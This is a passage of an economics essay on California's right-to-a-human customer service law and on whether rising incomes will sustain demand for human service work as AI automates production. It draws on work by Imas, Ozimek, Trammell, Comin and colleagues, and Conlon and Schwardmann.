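It is not yet clear how strictly California will enforce the law. At $20 an hour, the 39 extra agents that the company in the table needs when everyone tries the bot would cost about $2 million a year. If a court counted a year of unanswered requests as one violation, the fine would be at most $5,000, and the company would save money by ignoring the law. If the court counted each request separately, 1,000 of them could cost nearly $10 million. CalChamber asked legislators to rule out counting by call or customer, but the enacted text does not rule it out.

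Legislative staff expected the state's justice department to spend at least a few hundred thousand dollars a year if it hired staff for enforcement, and nothing if it didn't pursue cases. A prosecutor would also have to show that the company's standards were not commercially reasonable, which may be hard in a year with unusually many calls.

Some companies may close their phone lines before the law takes effect. The law does not require a phone line from a company that has none on 1 January 2027, provided customers can promptly reach a person in another way. In the June version of the bill, the cutoff was 1 January 2026, which had already passed. The later date gives companies time to close their lines, though doing so would annoy many customers outside California as well.

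If companies offer the right only to Californians, researchers could measure its effects more easily by comparing how often customers in California and other states use the same bot, ask for a person and leave the company. If most companies find it simpler to give everyone the same service, researchers will lose that comparison, but millions of customers in other states will also be able to reach a person.

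## Whether people will keep paying for human service as they grow richer

California's law keeps some human agents employed by requiring large companies to provide them. Several economists expect that as machines make most things cheaper, people will spend much of the money they have left over on being served by other people. If they are right, customers' own spending will keep many more people in service jobs than the law does, even if machines can do all the work.

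### Jobs that outlived a machine

Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, cites music as a case where people kept paying for human performers after machines could replace them. Edwin Votey invented the player piano, which reads music from a paper roll, in 1895, but hotels and bars still hire pianists. Recorded music was a bigger threat to musicians, who campaigned against "canned music" after the first full-length film with synchronised sound came out in 1927. Yet people still pay to hear terrible bands in bars, even though they can hear the greatest concerts ever recorded almost for free. The United States now has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850.

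Ozimek sees the same taste in restaurants that keep waiters alongside ordering tablets, and in the 67,500 travel agents who still have jobs although anyone can book online. He thinks the human touch is a "normal good", meaning people buy more of it as their incomes rise. If AI makes a country much richer, he expects more demand for fine dining, personal trainers and handmade goods.

One commenter objected that the number of musicians has not kept up with the population. On Ozimek's chart, it has grown about two and a half times since 1900, while the population has grown about four and a half times, from 76 million to over 340 million. That leaves roughly 45% fewer musicians per head, although Americans are several times richer. The count may miss people who play at weekends and have another main job. Even so, recorded music seems to have met much of the extra demand that higher incomes would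 otherwise have brought to musicians.

Ozimek accepts that machines are often cheaper or better than people. Cinema musicians disappeared, and factories make most furniture. His examples show that some jobs survive because people like dealing with people, but not how many do.

### Imas's relational sector

Alex Imas's April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, a forecast for the whole economy, describes a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. The sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, art and crafts. Machines can do most of the tasks in a relational job. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Imas gave the example of a doctor who has handed over everything except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them.

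Imas argues that as AI makes automated products cheap, people's real incomes rise and they spend a larger share on relational services. A similar shift happened in farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now, because farms became far more productive and people can only eat so much.

Imas uses a family of demand equations that economists call nonhomothetic CES. "Nonhomothetic" means that people buy a different mix of things as they get richer. *Some notes on nonhomothetic CES demand* (2025) derives the equation for each product, and dividing one by another gives the ratio between spending on relational services (S_R) and on automated products (S_A):

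S_R / S_A = (P_R / P_A)^(1 − σ) × Y^((1 − σ)(ε_R − ε_A))

P_R and P_A are the two prices, and Y is real income. The two ε values determine how strongly spending on each product grows with income. The number σ measures how readily people swap one product for the other when prices change. If σ is below 1, people mostly want both products, as with food and housing. If it is above 1, they readily switch to the cheaper one, as with two brands of coffee.

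Suppose a household spends 20% of its income on human service and 80% on automated products. The automated products become 90% cheaper, while the household's dollar income and the price of human service stay the same. With the values from the example in *Some notes on nonhomothetic CES demand* (σ = 0.5, and ε values of 1.5 and 0.5), the exponents on relative price and real income are both one half. Real income rises about 4.6 times. The share spent on human service rises from 20% to 63%, so the household buys about three times as much of it.

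The result reverses if people readily swap one for the other. The second row of the table sets σ at 2 and swaps the two ε values, so that richer people favour human service just as strongly. In both rows, a 1% rise in income initially raises spending on human service by about 1.6%.

| How readily people swap | Effect of higher income on the ratio | Effect of the price change on the ratio | Share spent on human service afterwards |
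|---|---|---|---|
| Not readily (σ = 0.5) | × 2.1 | × 3.2 | 63% |
| Readily (σ = 2) | × 4.3 | × 0.1 | 10% |

A growing taste for human service isn't enough to preserve service jobs. People also have to see a human waiter or nurse as providing a different service from a machine, not just a more expensive version of the same one.

### What past growth can tell us

The main historical evidence comes from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, a 2015 working paper by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, revised in 2020. They fitted the same kind of equations to data on farming, manufacturing and services in 39 countries to separate the effect of rising incomes from that of changing prices.

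Imas reports that income effects explain over 75% of past shifts between sectors. The working paper gives "over 73%", and Comin says "over 90%" in *Income drives the economy, not prices* (2021), an article from his university. The working paper's figure is for services relative to manufacturing, and it attributes any overlap between income and price effects to prices. For farming relative to manufacturing, income explains 98%. These figures are shares of the change that the model predicts within countries. Other methods give less weight to income. Comin and his co-authors cite a US study by Boppart that found income and price effects roughly equal.

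Even if income was the main force pushing people towards services, its effect was fairly weak. In the average country, a 1% rise in income raised spending on services by 1.14%. In the Netherlands, which was already rich, the figure for 2000 was 1.04%. If that figure stayed the same, a country that became ten times richer would raise the share of its spending on services by only about a tenth, for example from 60% to 66%. Imas's argument therefore requires spending on relational services to respond to income much more strongly than spending on services in general.

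AI would probably also change prices far more than past growth did. By Comin and colleagues' estimates, a tenfold rise in the relative price of services would multiply the ratio of service to manufacturing jobs by about 2.7, while a tenfold rise in real consumption would raise it by only about 18%. Income had the larger effect in the past because it changed far more than relative prices did.

In their data, higher prices for services favoured service jobs because people don't readily swap services for manufactured goods (they estimate an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.57). People generally don't give up haircuts because fridges have become cheaper, for example. But a customer can easily swap a phone call with a human agent for one with a bot if both can change a booking. We can learn little about that choice from an estimate for whole sectors.

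Imas has rough evidence on relational services in particular. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. But these categories cover more than human service. Entertainment includes televisions, and a restaurant bill pays for food and rent as well as the waiter.

Imas also cites Joachim Hubmer, who found in data on all consumer spending that richer households devote a larger share to goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce. That supports Imas's claim about tastes. Hubmer also found that technological changes counteracted this effect by reducing the share of national income that goes to workers. Imas accepts that this share may keep falling. He claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy.

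### What people pay for a human hand

Imas argues that relational goods should appeal so strongly to the rich because people want what others can't have. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that a random group couldn't get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off.

Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-generated one. The researchers think people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. On the podcast, Imas described the comparison as one copy against 500 and said exclusivity made no difference to the value of the AI prints, which doesn't match the 21% in his essay. In both accounts, exclusivity added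 more value to the human-made prints.

Exclusivity is a poor basis for a large number of jobs, though. If diners valued a human waiter because other people couldn't have one, the appeal would shrink as more restaurants hired waiters. Imas could answer that a teacher's or nurse's attention is always exclusive, because someone else can't have the same hour of it. That is true, but people may want that hour because it helps them, and a machine might help them as much.

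Other research suggests that whether people prefer human work depends on what the purchase is for. Knowledge at Wharton describes four studies by Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni on products that express something about the buyer. When machine-made and handmade glasses cost the same, people preferred machine-made lenses, which they expected to be more uniform, but overwhelmingly preferred handmade frames, because they wanted something unusual. Participants were also much more open to a robot removing a tattoo than applying one, although the researchers told them the result would be identical whether a robot or a person did the work.

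Most customer service is more like the lenses than the frames. Someone disputing a phone bill wants the right amount, and usually benefits from being treated exactly like other customers. The work of a hotel receptionist or a wine waiter may be more like the frames.

People are also less willing to pay for human work than their opinions of it suggest. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), 654 people read part of a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower but were willing to pay as much, and do as much work, to read the end. Columbia Business School reports an exercise in which people valued art labelled as AI-made 62% less than art labelled as human-made, but rated human art as more creative and valuable only when they saw it next to AI art. A company prompts that comparison if it offers both human and automated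 service, but not if it has replaced all its staff.

### A market for computer games

The most thorough test of whether buyers pay more for human work found that they don't. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market with 1,025 American participants and more than 1,600 computer games.

In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. They started each one from a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, testing the game after each round. A language model designed other games without human help. It received one standard request to make the basic game more creative and fun, wrote one paragraph of ideas, and passed it to the same coding agent, but couldn't test or revise the result.

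The participants then acted as buyers, stating the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the improved game for at least a minute instead of the basic one. A random price determined whether they got it, which gave them a reason to answer honestly, and any payment came out of their earnings. Designers received a bonus equal to the buyer's offer.

Buyers offered $0.47 on average for the AI's games and $0.37 for the amateurs' games. Conlon and Schwardmann then recruited 180 professionals, including game developers, graphic designers and content creators, and had 549 new buyers judge the results. The professionals' games also earned less than the AI's, and buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. Before watching the AI work, the amateurs had expected their own game to earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and the professionals had expected 17 cents more.

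To test whether people value human design for its own sake, the researchers told some buyers whether a person or an AI had designed each game. Across all the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones when they didn't know the origin, and 6.0 cents more when they did. It also made no difference whether buyers knew that their money would go to the human designer. Buyers mostly took in what they were told about a game's origin, and later recalled it correctly 93% of the time.

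Telling people whether a human or an AI designed a game could still have had a modest effect. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents either way on the difference between 6.8 and 6.0 cents. The games sold for about 37 cents, and a preference for human designers worth 6 or 7 cents could have gone undetected. That would have been just about enough to cancel the AI's advantage.

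The "human" games were also partly machine-made, since an AI wrote all their code. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) report in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* that, in research by Mandel and Imas, even slight AI involvement sharply reduced what people would pay for art. The buyers may have seen the choice as between two AI games, one of which had a human adviser. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about handmade goods, but it would be discouraging for companies that plan to automate nearly everything and charge extra for the remaining human involvement, as with Imas's doctor.

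How people value a one-minute game is a poor guide to how they value nursing, because the game's designer finishes before the player starts and never learns whether the player enjoyed it. A patient deals with the nurse directly, perhaps for days, and may care that the nurse has chosen to pay attention. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that buyers who know the producer might show a preference that a label can't bring out. They expect their results to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets dominated by stars.

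Waiters are an intermediate case. Diners meet the waiter, but they come for the meal, and many would accept less personal service for a lower bill. A phone agent is a stranger whom the customer talks to for ten minutes about something with a definite answer. The call is a live conversation, unlike a game, but it offers less of a relationship than a nurse or even a regular waiter does. The experiment therefore weakens the case for human phone agents more than the case for nurses.

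### New things to buy

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch, objects that Imas's model leaves out products that don't exist yet. In a comment under Imas's essay, he says that the rich have probably always spent more than the poor on human performers. Yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages, spend almost none of their income on performers. He attributes this to inventors continually coming up with other things to buy.

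On Patel's podcast, Trammell imagined a Mongolian economist in the distant past predicting the effects of automation. If the only goods were horses, yogurt, yurts and singers, the economist might conclude that people would soon have enough of the first three and spend the rest of their money on singers. People instead spent money on new goods, such as cars and phones.

Households may spend less on human service even as automated products get cheaper, because new automated products can take up the savings. Suppose a household spends $20 of every $100 on human service and $80 on automated products. If those products become 90% cheaper and the household buys 50% more of them, they cost $12, leaving $88. But if the household then spends $70 on newly invented automated products, it has only $18 left for human service, less than it spent before.

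Imas replies that Trammell is asking a different question, about labour's share of all income in the very long run, whereas Imas is asking which sectors will gain spending and workers once AI has made most products cheap. He also points to billionaires, who can already buy any machine-made product but still pay for handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell answers that this is like predicting a modern American's spending from that of a rich person in medieval England, who could not buy most of what Americans buy today.

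Trammell's argument is stronger, because today's rich can only choose among today's products. New products can replace human service, as the banking app recently did with some of bank tellers' work. But Trammell says the outcome could go either way, and new relational services may also appear. On the podcast, Imas agreed that labour's share could fall to zero if new automated products appeared fast enough and new human services did not. He wants researchers to measure what people would pay for the same service with and without a person at each stage, which hardly anyone has done.

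### Who could afford it and what it would pay

Even if people keep wanting human service, only the rich may be able to afford it. McGurk and Khachaturov expect the people who profit from AI to be the main buyers, along with institutions that need a human to take responsibility. They think such work could pay well but employ few people.

A rough calculation shows the trade-off between jobs and pay. Suppose a town has 100 households with an average income of $60,000, and the richest 20 receive half of all income, or $3 million. If they spend 30% of it on human service and nobody else buys any, the resulting $900,000 could pay 15 people $60,000 each or 30 people $30,000 each. If the rich spent 15% and invested more, the money would pay for half as many jobs at either wage. On his podcast, Patel made a similar point about Mark Zuckerberg, who keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares and spends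 little of it on services.

Displaced workers could push wages down further by competing for these jobs. Imas gave the example of telephone operators, whose work American phone companies automated between 1920 and 1940. Most found other jobs, but at lower pay. He thinks a slow process like this might be worse for workers than a sudden crisis, because governments respond faster to emergencies.

Some evidence suggests that spending on luxuries creates both low-paid and high-paid work. In *Income-Driven Labor Market Polarization*, Comin, Danieli and Mestieri find that as people get richer, they spend more on sectors that rely heavily on both low-skill and high-skill workers. In their model, this explains 90% of the growth in low-skill occupations' share of all wages and 35% of the growth in high-skill occupations' share. A customer service agent who loses a middle-wage job may therefore find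 that the new openings are in care and hospitality, which often pay less.

Ozimek proposes a wage subsidy, which would raise low pay and make employers more willing to hire. He thinks a country made rich by AI could afford one, and that the difficulty is political. The subsidy works only if customers still want some human service, because it lowers the cost of hiring workers but doesn't change what customers prefer. In the town above, a subsidy of $15,000 for each of the 30 workers would raise their pay to $45,000 and cost $450,000 a year, or 7.5% of all income.

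### Whether the taste would last

People may also stop wanting human service as they get used to machines. Puntoni expects the opposite, because he thinks the wish for something unique is fundamental. He thinks handmade things may become more attractive as machines make more of everything else. That is plausible for glasses frames and tattoos, because their owners want to look different.

Imas made a different argument about company and care, suggesting that people who prefer human company are more likely to find a partner and have children, so evolution might preserve or even strengthen the preference. But evolution takes many generations, while customers got used to cash machines in a few decades. Today's adults could easily lose the habit of talking to shop assistants without any change in human nature. Children who grow up with capable AI tutors and assistants may never acquire it, and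 we cannot learn what those children will want from experiments on today's adults.

### Proving that a person did the work

A lasting premium for human service depends on customers being able to tell that they are getting it. In the market for computer games, buyers who didn't know who had designed a game put the chance that it was a human at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for people's, so they couldn't tell the two apart. A seller could pass off an AI's work as human and collect any premium. If buyers came to suspect this, honest sellers would lose the premium too.

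McGurk and Khachaturov propose a system for verifying human work, which they want governments to treat as a protection for workers, not a luxury label. Because most work will combine people and AI, the system would record people's part in it, such as who made the final decision and who is legally responsible. Workers could take their records from one platform to another, and auditors would check any system that scored people on how human their work seemed. They don't want to rely on software that detects AI-made text or images, because its reliability is still disputed.

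Existing tools only partly certify a person's role in a piece of work. The Content Credentials standard can attach a record of edits and AI use to an image, but it doesn't show whether a person's judgement mattered to the result. A fuller record could require companies to monitor their staff constantly. McGurk and Khachaturov instead want limited statements about the person's role, and would rule out tracking workers' emotions. Certificates could also cost more than poorly paid care workers can afford, although their work is among the most dependent on a human being.

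Patients in a clinic and diners in a restaurant can see that a person is serving them. Phone and chat customers need some proof, because current bots can sound and write like people. Laws that make bots identify themselves help, but they don't cover a human agent who pastes in whatever an AI suggests, as agents could with Alibaba's assistant. McGurk and Khachaturov would ask whether the person's judgement, attention or responsibility is part of what the customer is buying. An agent who can overrule the AI and approve an exception would pass that test, but one who only reads its answers aloud probably would not, and customers would have little reason to pay more for the call.
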